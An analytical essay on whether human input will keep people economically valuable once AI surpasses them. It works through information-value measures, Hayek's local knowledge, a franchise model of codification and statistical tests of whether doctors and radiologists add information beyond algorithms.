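# Human input as a source of signal, and the value of people after AI surpasses them

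## The claim and the terms needed to test it

In work on artificial intelligence (AI), human input means the information, judgement and feedback that people give to automated systems and to whoever runs them. Examples include a doctor's bedside observation, a data labeller's choice between two chatbot answers, a shop manager's hunch about next week's demand, and a reply to an opinion poll. Some economists, companies and AI researchers hold that this input will keep people in economic and social roles even after AI outperforms them at most tasks, because machines cannot get it from anywhere else.

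The strongest form of the argument runs as follows. Good decisions depend on facts that reach a decision-maker only through people. A more intelligent decision-maker still needs those facts to reason from. As machines make everything else cheap, the facts that only people can supply increasingly limit what anyone can produce. A firm that drops people will therefore make worse decisions than a rival that keeps them, so it has a reason to pay to keep them involved.

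Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make this argument for one kind of input, the judgement of whether work is correct. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people in every area.) In their theoretical model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows and knowledge accumulates, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time, which does not get cheaper in the same way. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check widens until checking limits growth. This conclusion depends heavily on their view that AI systems checking one another will share blind spots.

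The industry version of the claim comes from Brendan Foody, whose company Mercor hires experts to train AI models. In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an October 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview, he said it would be no surprise if most high-end knowledge workers were training models within five years. He said the bottleneck is expertise that nobody has written down, as in many areas of law, where the right approach exists mainly in practitioners' heads. Foody sells access to such experts, which is a reason to discount his forecast somewhat, but Mercor does pay for the expertise it says is scarce and had advertised for poets at $150 an hour.

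*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, denies the claim outright, arguing that once a superintelligence exists, "almost no problems benefit from including humans in the mix". Its main example is chess, where a human and a machine together now play better than a human alone but worse than the machine alone. *AI Needs Us?* takes the opposite position and extends the claim even to a superintelligence, arguing that humans are too complex for it to simulate.

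As of December 2026, AI has passed human experts in parts of mathematics, medicine and software, and is less reliable elsewhere. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). In medicine, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

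### Three kinds of signal

A signal is an observation that changes the probabilities a decision-maker should assign to something that matters to the decision. This definition deliberately excludes skill, effort and charm, and it requires specifying what the signal is about. For example, a shop manager's remark that the road outside will close on Friday is a signal about Friday's sales, but not about next year's fashions.

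Human signals come in at least three kinds, and machines threaten each by a different route.

The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case for markets over central planning on knowledge of local circumstances. This includes facts such as which machine is idle, which customer is about to leave or how tired the patient looks. A person knows such facts because of where they are. A machine can displace that person without being especially clever if it gets access to the same place through a camera, a sensor or better records.

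Judgement of quality or correctness is a different kind of input, because the person and the machine may have the same material. When an editor and a language model read the same paragraph, the editor contributes a verdict on it. Better machines directly threaten this kind of input, as do automatic tests where they exist. The Riemann proof came as computer code that a program could check step by step, but most human work has no such checker.

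The last kind is knowledge of what people want. When the question is whether a patient would accept a risky operation, the patient is more than an observer, because the patient's own attitude is the fact in question. People are the origin of this information, but not necessarily the only way to get it. If a model accurately predicts the patient's answer from earlier answers, asking again adds little. An obvious objection is that someone has to compare the predictions with real people to know they are accurate, and keep comparing as people change.

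Quality and preference can differ even within a single job. Foody's interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, mentioned studies in which readers often preferred AI-written poems to human ones that people with trained taste thought better. When Cowen asked whose side Mercor takes, Foody answered that it depends on what the AI laboratory wants to optimise. A poet could be hired to judge which poem is good or to predict which one users will like. These tasks supply different signals, and a model could replace poets at one long before the other.

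### Other reasons for keeping people

People may keep their roles for reasons unrelated to signals, and three of these reasons regularly get confused with the claim. The economist Daniel Susskind discusses close variants of all three in *What will remain for people to do*.

Human labour may be cheaper than the machines and computing power that would replace it. Susskind notes that robots can fold laundry more productively than people, but they cost so much that hiring a cleaner makes more sense. This can hold even if machines become better at everything. Lionel Messi might be the world's fastest knitter as well as its best footballer, but somebody else should knit because every hour he spent knitting would be an hour away from football. Under this principle, which economists call comparative advantage, work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it. It doesn't guarantee people much work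 or a living wage, and in some of Susskind's earlier models wages fall to zero.

The line between this case and the claim is slightly blurred. Suppose a shop manager counts stock by hand because cameras would cost more. The count is a real signal, and the shop would suffer without it. But the machine could get the same signal from cameras, so the manager's position depends on their price and will disappear when that price falls.

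Customers may also like dealing with humans. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, which sells a highly standardised product that machines can easily make. After years of automating its shops, the company decided that this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that details such as handwritten notes on cups got more customers to stay. Customers supplied the human signal in this case by staying or leaving. Nothing suggests that Starbucks hired the baristas because they knew something its systems did not.

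In chess, too, computers beat every human player, and the human game has become more popular. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* explores how even a mild preference for goods that are human by nature might keep up the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work. Susskind is more doubtful, because tastes change and few people would insist on a human doctor if a machine were much better.

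Finally, people have rights. A voter does not have to show that a ballot improves the government's information, and a perfect forecast of the result would not justify cancelling the election. Similarly, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that it is a category error to treat lost wages as evidence of lost human worth. Some people also hold that a human judge ought to pass sentence, however good a machine's record is. Susskind observes that this position can survive progress in AI only if it is about who decides. Someone who defends human judges because they decide better is making a claim about outcomes, which better machines could overturn.

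If a role survives for one of these reasons, its survival does not confirm the claim about signals, and the role could survive even if the claim is false.

### Information and its value

To find out whether a person's signal matters, one has to ask what it adds to the signals already in hand. Let Y be the outcome of interest, A the machine's signal and H the human's. Conditional mutual information is the average number of bits by which H reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has A:

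I(Y; H | A) = Ent(Y | A) − Ent(Y | A, H)

Ent is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. It is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certainty.

Bits say nothing about stakes, so a second measure is necessary. The value of information is the improvement in the best available decision, on average, when a signal is available. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, write it as a reduction in expected loss:

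v(S) = L₀ − L(S)

L₀ is the expected loss from the best decision without the signal S, and L(S) is the expected loss from the best decision with it. The value of S cannot be negative, because a sensible decision-maker can ignore a useless signal. It is also an upper limit, because people who misread a signal or count the same evidence twice will get less out of it.

The marginal value of the human signal is then what it adds once the machine's is there:

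v(H | A) = v(A, H) − v(A)

Amin and colleagues mostly subtract the other way round, to measure what an AI adds to a doctor, but the arithmetic is the same. One of their examples shows that judging either party alone can be misleading. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy, and they work from different evidence, so their mistakes are independent. In a million patients, the AI flags 700 of the 1,000 sick and 9,990 of the healthy. A patient it flags therefore has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease, and the same is true of a patient the doctor flags. But only about 100 healthy patients are flagged by both, compared with 490 sick ones, so a patient with both flags has an 83.1% chance of having the disease.

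These figures are enough to calculate both measures. Before anyone is flagged, the average uncertainty about a patient is 0.0114 bits, which is low because nearly everyone is well. Knowing whether the AI has flagged the patient lowers it to 0.0077 bits, and also knowing the doctor's verdict lowers it to 0.0047. The doctor's conditional mutual information is the difference between the last two numbers, 0.0030 bits per patient.

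To calculate the value, suppose that treating a healthy person does as much harm as missing a sick one. With no signal, the best policy is to treat nobody, which results in 1,000 errors per million patients. This is still the best policy with the AI's signal alone, because treating everyone it flags would mean 9,990 needless treatments to catch 700 cases. So v(A) is zero, and v(H) is zero for the same reason. With both signals, the best policy is to treat the patients whom both have flagged, which leaves 510 missed cases and about 100 needless treatments. Errors fall from 1,000 to about 610, so the doctor's marginal value is about 390 avoided errors per million patients, even though the doctor's signal has no value on its own.

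(The AI's marginal value, given the doctor, is also 390. The two margins add up to twice the total, so nobody should read a margin as a fair share of the proceeds.)

Conversely, Amin and colleagues point out that if an AI and an expert both work from the same X-ray, each may be useful to a layman while adding almost nothing to the other. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports a related experiment, which tested what AI adds to people and not the reverse. Participants gained more over working alone when the AI model they used had more of the information that human judgements lacked.

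A human signal that adds no bits about Y cannot improve any decision that depends on Y, but a signal that does add bits may still be worthless. In the example, the AI's flag removes about a third of the initial uncertainty but does not, by itself, change anyone's treatment. The two measures coincide under log loss, a scoring rule that penalises a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Most work is not rewarded this way, so the two measures can differ.

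### Total and marginal value

The same subtraction applies to one more person among many. Suppose a firm wants to estimate its customers' average taste, and its loss is the square of its error. Its initial uncertainty, measured as a variance, is 1, and each customer's answer carries independent noise with a variance of 1. After n answers, the remaining variance is 1/(1 + n). The first answer removes 0.5 of the variance. A hundred answers together remove 0.99, but the hundredth alone removes only about 0.0001.

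AI companies may be unable to do without human data and still hardly notice the loss of any one contributor. Arguments for the importance of human input usually concern its total value, but a labeller looking for work next month depends on the value of one more person's answers. That value rises again if tastes change and the old answers become outdated, or if a company needs to know what a particular customer wants, since a hundred other people's answers are then a poor substitute.

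### The order of questions

Anyone judging a particular role can ask the following questions in order. The early ones are often the easiest to answer, and a "no" to either of the first two makes the next few unnecessary.

1. What does the person know? The answer should name an observation and the outcome it bears on. "Experience" is too vague to test.
2. Does it add anything to what the machine already has? A doctor who reads the same scan as the AI may be excellent and still add nothing.
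3. Does it improve decisions, in the hands of the people and systems that will actually use it?
4. Can a machine supply it instead, through a sensor, an automatic test or a model of the person? Cost matters here as well as possibility.
5. Does the supply last? Foody explained the poets' $150 an hour by the fact that a model taught once can apply the lesson for billions of users. That is a good reason to pay well for the lesson and a poor reason to expect a second booking.
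6. Who is paid? A valuable signal may earn its source very little, and the cost of the cheapest machine substitute caps the wage.
7. What follows if the answer to any of these is no? For the shop manager it may mean the end of the job, unless customers like having a manager about. The voter keeps the vote.

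## What people on the spot know, and whether it can be taken over

The idea that local knowledge gives people lasting economic value comes from what economists call the socialist calculation debate. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that factories and machinery could have genuine market prices only if people owned them privately, so a central planner could not allocate them efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s and early 1940s that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and thought a computer could solve the planner's equations in under a second.

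Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that this kind of solution assumes away the real problem. If one mind had all the relevant facts, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic, but the facts are scattered among millions of people. A panel of experts might hold most scientific knowledge, but no panel knows where there is spare stock to cover a late delivery, or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty.

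Hayek thought that local knowledge could not be sent to a central authority as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. The facts also go out of date quickly. He therefore wanted decisions left to the "man on the spot", who needs to know little about the rest of the economy beyond its prices. If a source of tin is lost, the price of tin rises, and people all over the world use less of it without knowing why.

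Hayek's argument was about which people should decide, so it does not show that the one on the spot has to be a person. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes Patty, an AI chatbot in the headsets of Burger King staff, which alerts them when a soda fountain is running low. A low soda fountain is the kind of fact Hayek had in mind, local and useful for perhaps an hour, and with Patty no employee has to notice it.

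### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

A sensor can report that a soda fountain is low because that fact is easy to state, but much of what experienced people know is harder to put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." People ride bicycles without being able to explain how they balance. Medical students can read lists of symptoms in a textbook, but they learn to recognise a disease only at the bedside. Polanyi accepted that motion studies could identify some of the movements that make up a skill, but he thought they would always be incomplete, because a learner who has mastered these movements still has to discover how to coordinate them.

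Tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, was a serious obstacle to automation when programmers had to write down every rule. It is less of one for a system that learns from examples. In Polanyi's account of teaching, a good pupil works out from practice something that the teacher could never say, and a model trained on enough cases can do much the same. One of his everyday examples of tacit knowledge was recognising a face, which computers now do well. Cosmos Institute, which is generally sceptical about AI planning, concedes that computers now drive well too, although Polanyi had held that no schooling in the theory of the motor car could replace a driver's skill.

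Knowledge can be tacit and still be alienable, which means that someone can transfer it away from the person who first had it. Knowledge can also be easy to state but hard to transfer, such as "the supplier's driver is ill today", which is useful only to someone who hears it in time. To take over what a person knows, a machine needs the cues that person responds to and enough records of what happened afterwards to learn from them.

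In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI is making much more knowledge alienable. They call the process codification, meaning that what a person knows ends up in records or model weights that others can copy. Sometimes this only means digitising old paperwork. In other cases a model picks up experts' habits from transcripts or eye-tracking data, or finds patterns that no person knew, as in fraud detection. A shopkeeper once had the advantage of knowing which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. They think Walmart's head office, with detailed data from every till, can now have that advantage instead.

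### Who should control the café

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig study the effects of codification using a model with two local managers and a headquarters, as in a franchise with two cafés. Each manager can invest effort in learning what the neighbourhood likes, and headquarters can invest too, for example in a forecasting system. The parties can't write an enforceable contract for these investments because they can't foresee every situation in which the investments will matter. Each party therefore bears the full cost of its own investment but expects only a share of the proceeds, so all of them tend to invest too little. Whoever owns the cafés has more to fall back on if negotiations fail, and so has a stronger reason to invest.

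The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which credits each party with what it adds on joining the others, averaged over every order in which they could join. Three parties can join in six orders. In three of these, a given manager joins before headquarters and adds only what it can produce alone, since the model does not let the two managers team up without headquarters. In two, the manager joins last and completes the group. In the remaining one, the manager joins after headquarters but before the other manager.

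Let v be what an extra unit of a manager's effort produces when the manager works with headquarters and has only the one café. Working alone, the manager gets αv from the same effort, where α is local autonomy and lies between 0 and 1. If headquarters can run both cafés as a system, the effort produces λv, where λ is the coordination gain and is at least 1. Let g be what the effort produces when everybody takes part. The manager's reward for the extra unit is then:

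Manager owns the café: g/3 + v/6 + αv/2

Headquarters owns both cafés: g/3 + λv/6

The second line assumes that headquarters can use the manager's knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig first work out Hayek's case, where it cannot. A café is then useless without the manager who knows it, so owning the second café adds nothing while its manager is absent. λ therefore drops out of the second line, and the manager's reward under central ownership is only g/3 + v/6. If α is 0.2 and v is 1, the manager's reward is 0.267 as an owner and 0.167 otherwise, leaving aside g/3, which is the same either way. Headquarters has the same incentive in both cases, so the manager should own the café, however large the potential gains from coordination.

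Once AI has codified the knowledge, headquarters can own it along with the café. The λ comes back, and the manager's reward is higher under central ownership if

λ > 1 + 3α

With α at 0.2 the threshold is 1.6, so running the cafés together would have to make effort 60% more productive. Headquarters always has a stronger reason to invest when it owns both cafés, so above the threshold everyone's incentives improve and central ownership must be more efficient. Central ownership can also be more efficient below the threshold. If λ is 1.5, the manager's reward falls slightly, from 0.267 to 0.25, which leaves the manager less reason to go on learning about the neighbourhood, but the chain still gains overall if headquarters' investment matters enough.

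Headquarters also has to be able to digest what it collects. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits per second, which is one reason head offices have traditionally delegated. With N similar sites, of which headquarters can process K, the sufficient condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For ten sites and the same α of 0.2, the threshold is about 2.5 if headquarters can process five of them and about 1.24 if it can process all ten. Doubling the capacity roughly halves the gain needed because sites that headquarters cannot process contribute no coordination gain. AI can therefore strengthen the case for central control by processing more of the reports that already arrive, even if it adds no new information about any site.

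Some of the model's assumptions are strong. In the model, a café produces nothing without the old manager's knowledge, whereas a real café sells a fair amount of coffee on a new manager's first day. The model also uses the same λ whether headquarters coordinates two sites or two hundred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any actual firm, so we can't tell from their paper which side of the threshold a given chain is on.

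The model is also about control, which is not quite the same as employment. The manager's effort still adds something after codification, so headquarters may well still employ one. But headquarters can now produce something without a manager, so the manager has less bargaining power.

### Evidence from shops

The best evidence that headquarters can take over decisions from people on the spot predates modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system at headquarters that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said its co-founder, Debbi Fields. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock and how much of it.

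Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to the growth of large firms. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. These figures are weaker evidence, since a chain can grow through cheap purchasing or mergers and still leave its managers plenty of discretion. Mrs. Fields and Walmart did move decisions to the centre, but they are only two companies, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig chose to illustrate the point. They also say that past trends need not predict what more powerful AI will do.

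### What might resist codification

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several reasons decisions might stay local. People are still better at some physical and social perception, such as reading a fleeting expression or a tone of voice. They may also handle rare cases better, because a model trained on past data has seen few of them. The more unusual a person's tastes are, the harder it is to predict what they want. The law may also require a licensed doctor or pilot, or forbid a company from pooling the data it would need to decide centrally.

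They expect most of people's advantage to shrink. The arguments about perception and rare cases depend on people staying better at something, but AI systems keep collecting unusual cases and learning more from each. People would then still contribute something real that AI can't, but only in ever rarer situations.

For rare cases this seems broadly right. The Microsoft system that outperformed physicians on difficult published diagnoses has already weakened the medical example. But somebody had examined those patients and written down the findings, so the result is stronger evidence about reasoning from the facts than about gathering them. Rare cases can also be disproportionately important. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that the dangerous mistakes in radiology happen in rare cases, and a hospital might keep a specialist for a handful of patients a year.

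The legal argument is different because a licensing rule does not weaken as models improve, and only legislators can change it. A rule that requires a human pilot may also keep the pilot in the cockpit even if the pilot knows nothing the autopilot doesn't, in which case the job survives for reasons unrelated to signals.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say less about whether people will cooperate. In April 2026 Meta announced a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, saying its models needed real examples of how people use computers. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reported that more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the tool and that Meta had begun to let staff pause the logging or apply for an exemption. By September Meta had suspended the programme after further trouble, including an internal leak of the collected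 data (*Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, Business Standard, 2026). Meta's engineers are unusually well placed to object, and warehouse workers may not be. Still, the technology to record something can exist for years before an employer is able to use it.

### Could AI favour the café owner instead?

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that the model describes a real possibility but argues that the opposite is also possible. He says much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in areas such as marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already codifies many local decisions. AI could give headquarters' skills to the person running the restaurant, who could then forecast demand and manage stock like a large chain and might not need the chain at all. He adds that AI is spreading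 fast, with 40% of American adults under 65 using generative AI by late 2024.

In the model's terms, Goldfarb is saying that AI raises α. If a manager's effort alone could produce 60% of what it produces with headquarters, instead of 20%, the two-café threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for knowledge flowing outwards in this way, but they think the centre still has the advantage where sites depend heavily on one another. That seems likely for a chain whose outlets share warehouses and suppliers, and much less likely for a single restaurant with its own menu.

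Goldfarb's argument is a good reason to doubt that everything will end up at headquarters, but it gives weaker support to the claim that people will be needed for what they know. If AI supplies the marketing and forecasting, the restaurant owner's knowledge of the neighbourhood may become the scarce input, which would support the claim. But if the same AI can learn about the neighbourhood from the restaurant's bookings and reviews, the owner could keep the business while contributing very little information to it.

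Decisions could stay local even without people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover there has to decide some things for itself.

### Knowledge that does not exist until someone acts

Economists in Hayek's tradition have a more basic objection, that all this treats his problem as one of collecting and processing data. Acemoglu (2023) had suggested that AI might change the old debate about planning. The economist Lynne Kiesling replied, in Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, that some of the relevant knowledge is not there to collect. People asked without any context what they would pay for a can of sparkling water probably can't say. They find out at an airport, with a can at $1.99 and a free fountain nearby, or after walking five miles in the heat.

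Hayek made a similar point about sellers in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He argued that competition is useful because it uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown, just as nobody would hold a race if they already knew who would win. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, Sony's portable cassette player. Sony's market research found no demand for a player that could not record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched it anyway in 1979, and the product helped create its own demand.

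This is a convincing objection to planning a whole economy from stored data. Sony could not have learned from a larger database how many Walkmans it could sell. The objection also explains why Walmart is not a counterexample to Hayek. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that planning inside a company works only because markets outside it supply the prices. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about socialism.

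For the same reason, the objection is much less useful to a shop manager. Walmart has market prices to work with, so its headquarters can go on taking decisions away from its stores even if Hayek is right about economies.

The objection is also weaker against an AI that takes part in the market. Davidson describes AI as working ahead of the market and outside it, which is true of a planner's forecast but not of software that sets a price, observes the result and tries another. *Markets, Agency, and Trust* examines AI agents that already trade in energy markets for their users, though it too maintains that they are no substitute for human cognition. In the sparkling water example, the customer's choice shows what the customer will pay, whoever sets the price. Only the buyer's knowledge depends on a person here, so the seller could be a machine.

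That leaves Morita's hunch that a product nobody had asked for was worth making. Cosmos Institute argues that this kind of alertness is hard to program because it does not follow from known data. That may be true, but Morita is famous because he was right, and a fair test would also count the executives whose hunches failed. An AI can presumably think of unusual products too, but nobody yet knows whether it would choose them better than a good entrepreneur. *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) summarises the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's doubt that AI can predict systems whose parts influence one another. If he is right, people will struggle to predict them too, and the sensible response is to experiment, which machines can also do.

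Cosmos Institute's other example is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. A transcript would miss the handshake and the pauses, and someone has to decide what to record. Better recording deals with part of this, but a model would also need thousands of similar meetings, with their outcomes, to learn from, and borrowers may refuse to have a camera in the room. For now, the manager's unease is probably a signal that the bank's systems lack, though that could change if banks start recording such meetings routinely.

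### Listing what a person knows

For a particular role, the practical approach is to go through some recent decisions and list each thing the person knew that affected those decisions, along with the outcome it was a signal about. Each item is then marked as something already in a record, something a sensor could capture, or something that can be known only by being that person.

| Who | What they know | What it is a signal about | Mark |
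|---|---|---|---|
| Shop manager | Last week's sales, hour by hour | Tomorrow's order | Recorded |
| Shop manager | The queue is putting people off | Sales lost today | Recordable by camera |
| Doctor | How breathless the patient looks | Whether the patient needs hospital care | Recordable by camera; a model also needs later outcomes |
| Data labeller | Which of two answers gets a date right | Accuracy | Usually recorded somewhere |
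| Data labeller | Which of two answers they like better | Their own taste | Known only by being that person |
| Patient | Whether they would accept a risky operation | Whether to operate | Known only by being that person |
| Voter | What they would give up for lower taxes | Their own priorities | Known only by being that person |

The last mark applies mostly to what people report about themselves. A shop manager's list may contain hardly any such items, since the tastes that matter to the shop are its customers'. Even these items might be partly taken over, since a model may be able to predict the answers.

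Each item in the middle group needs a note on what is delaying its recording, such as the price of a camera, a privacy law or staff who refuse. Employers already record a good deal. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes software that tracks workers' locations and how quickly they finish tasks.

People can easily count something as recorded when the record holds only a rough proxy for it. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist Bussewitz interviewed, adjusted medication for patients with chronic illnesses and often needed an interpreter to talk to them. Her employer tracked how long her appointments lasted, and managers told her to spend less time with patients. But they could not tell from an appointment's length alone how much time the patient needed.

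## Testing whether a person adds information the machine lacks

A list of what a person knows is only a list of candidates. A shop manager may sincerely believe that a look at the street outside predicts the day's sales, but perhaps it doesn't, or perhaps the forecasting system already gets the same information from the tills. To find out, one needs records of what the machine had to go on, what the person predicted and what happened afterwards. (For a voter or survey respondent, whose own attitude is the fact in question, the test is how well a model predicts their answers.)

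Comparing accuracy in such records doesn't show whether a person has information the machine lacks, because accuracy also depends on how well the person uses everything they know. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an invented outcome, the sum of two numbers, X and U, plus random noise. The machine has only X and makes the best possible use of it. The expert has both numbers but uses only whether each is positive or negative, and makes random errors as well. In simulations, the machine's mean squared error was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67. Rescaling the expert's forecasts to fit the outcomes as closely as possible still left an error of 1.92. Choosing the more accurate of the two would therefore discard the only source of information about U.

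In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl drew attention to evidence that simple formulas often predict better than experts. He also discussed an exception, which psychologists call the broken-leg case. A formula that predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema will fail in the week he breaks his leg, but anyone who has seen his cast will expect him to stay home. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows that whether a human and an AI together can do better than either alone depends on whether either can identify and correct the other's errors. It is not enough for the person to be right on some cases that the machine gets wrong. In a yes-or-no task, a person tossing a coin would be right on about half of the machine's errors, but the tosses wouldn't help anyone identify those errors.

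### Swapping the forecasts

Alur and colleagues turn the question into a statistical test. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to disprove, is that the expert adds nothing:

H₀: Y ⟂ Ŷ | X

Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the expert's forecast, and X is the machine's input. The symbol ⟂ means "is independent of", so under the null hypothesis someone who already knows X learns nothing more about the outcome from the forecast. Equivalently, the conditional mutual information I(Y; Ŷ | X) is zero. The test has four steps.

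1. Pair up cases in which the machine's inputs are identical, or as close as possible. For example, Ann and Bob arrive at a hospital with the same test results, and the doctor admits Ann and sends Bob home.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two forecasts, so that the data now show Bob admitted and Ann sent home. Leave the outcomes as they were.
3. Repeat this for all the pairs, say 1,000 times, to make 1,000 artificial data sets.
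4. Count the errors in the real data and in each artificial set. The p-value is roughly the share of artificial sets in which the forecasts do at least as well as in the real data.

If the doctor went only by the test results, it was chance that Ann rather than Bob got the bed, and the real data should look like one of the shuffled sets. If the doctor also noticed that Ann was grey and sweating, swapping the two decisions will usually make the forecasts worse, and the forecasts in the real data will be more accurate than those in nearly all the shuffled sets.

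A p-value of 0.001 means that an expert who knew nothing beyond the machine's inputs, X, would do at least this well about once in a thousand times. It is not the probability that the expert lacks extra information, and it does not measure how much extra information the expert has. The test does not require choosing a rival algorithm or modeling how the expert thinks. If the null hypothesis is false, the expert can add information to any algorithm that uses only X.

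### Doctors and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors decided whom to admit. The machine was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple tool that turns nine facts about a patient, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. An outcome counted as serious if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a serious outcome.

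| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Serious cases admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' judgement | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors admitted nearly everyone to avoid sending home a patient in danger. Admitting only patients with scores above 1 would have caught almost as many serious cases with fewer needless admissions, so a comparison of accuracy gives little reason to consult the doctors.

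The swap test gave a different answer. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. In 956 of them swapping made no difference, because the doctors had made the same decision about both patients or both had the same outcome. In 42 of the remaining 44, the doctors had admitted the patient with the serious outcome and sent the other one home. In two they had done the reverse. Chance alone would give about 22 each way, and the p-value was below 0.001. (With only 100 pairs the count was five to one, and the p-value of 0.061 missed the usual 5% standard.)

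No algorithm, however sophisticated, could therefore reproduce everything the doctors knew from those nine inputs alone. Alur and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have known which patients were taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include them, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have no record of taking them, but an emergency doctor can ask.

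The evidence is strong, but it concerns nine inputs to a score from 2000. A current AI system could read the patient's whole record and perhaps question the patient too, and the study doesn't show what a doctor would add to that. The tiny p-value also doesn't mean that the doctors knew a lot beyond those nine inputs. Their extra knowledge showed up in a few dozen pairs out of 1,000, although this is partly because they sent so few people home.

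### Cases that look alike to every feasible algorithm

Matching cases quickly become scarce. When Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the same patients by the nine inputs, they got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. With X-ray images, there would be hardly any matches.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, get round this by grouping cases that differ, but not in any way that a feasible algorithm can use. The analyst first chooses a class of models, F, which might be eight particular programs or every decision tree up to a certain size. A group of cases S is α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

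|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

The covariance measures how much a model's predictions rise and fall with the outcome. If α is small, no model in the class can separate the ill from the healthy very well within the group. The analyst divides all the cases into groups like this and checks in each one whether the expert's forecasts still track the outcome. If they do, the analyst predicts the outcome from the expert's forecast with a straight-line fit, and otherwise doesn't use the forecast.

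Alur and colleagues prove that within each group

error using the expert + 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of f + 2α

for every model f in the class, where the errors are mean squared errors. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and a doctor is right about 70% of the ill and 70% of the healthy. The covariance between forecast and outcome is then 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.1. If α is practically zero, no model can do better than giving everyone a 50% chance of being ill, which has an error of 0.25. Using the doctor's forecast reduces it to 0.21, exactly the 0.04 that the formula promises.

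If a class of models that answer only yes or no could account for everything the expert contributes, the covariance in each group provably could not exceed √(α/2). When α is 0.0002, that limit is 0.01, so a covariance of 0.1 would show that the expert was contributing something no model in the class could explain.

They tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists to detect partly or fully collapsed lungs. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But for 148 of the X-rays, or 29.6%, all eight algorithms gave a positive result, so their output did not distinguish the ill patients from the healthy ones. The radiologists could partly distinguish them. One correctly cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients in this group while identifying 84.0% of the ill ones.

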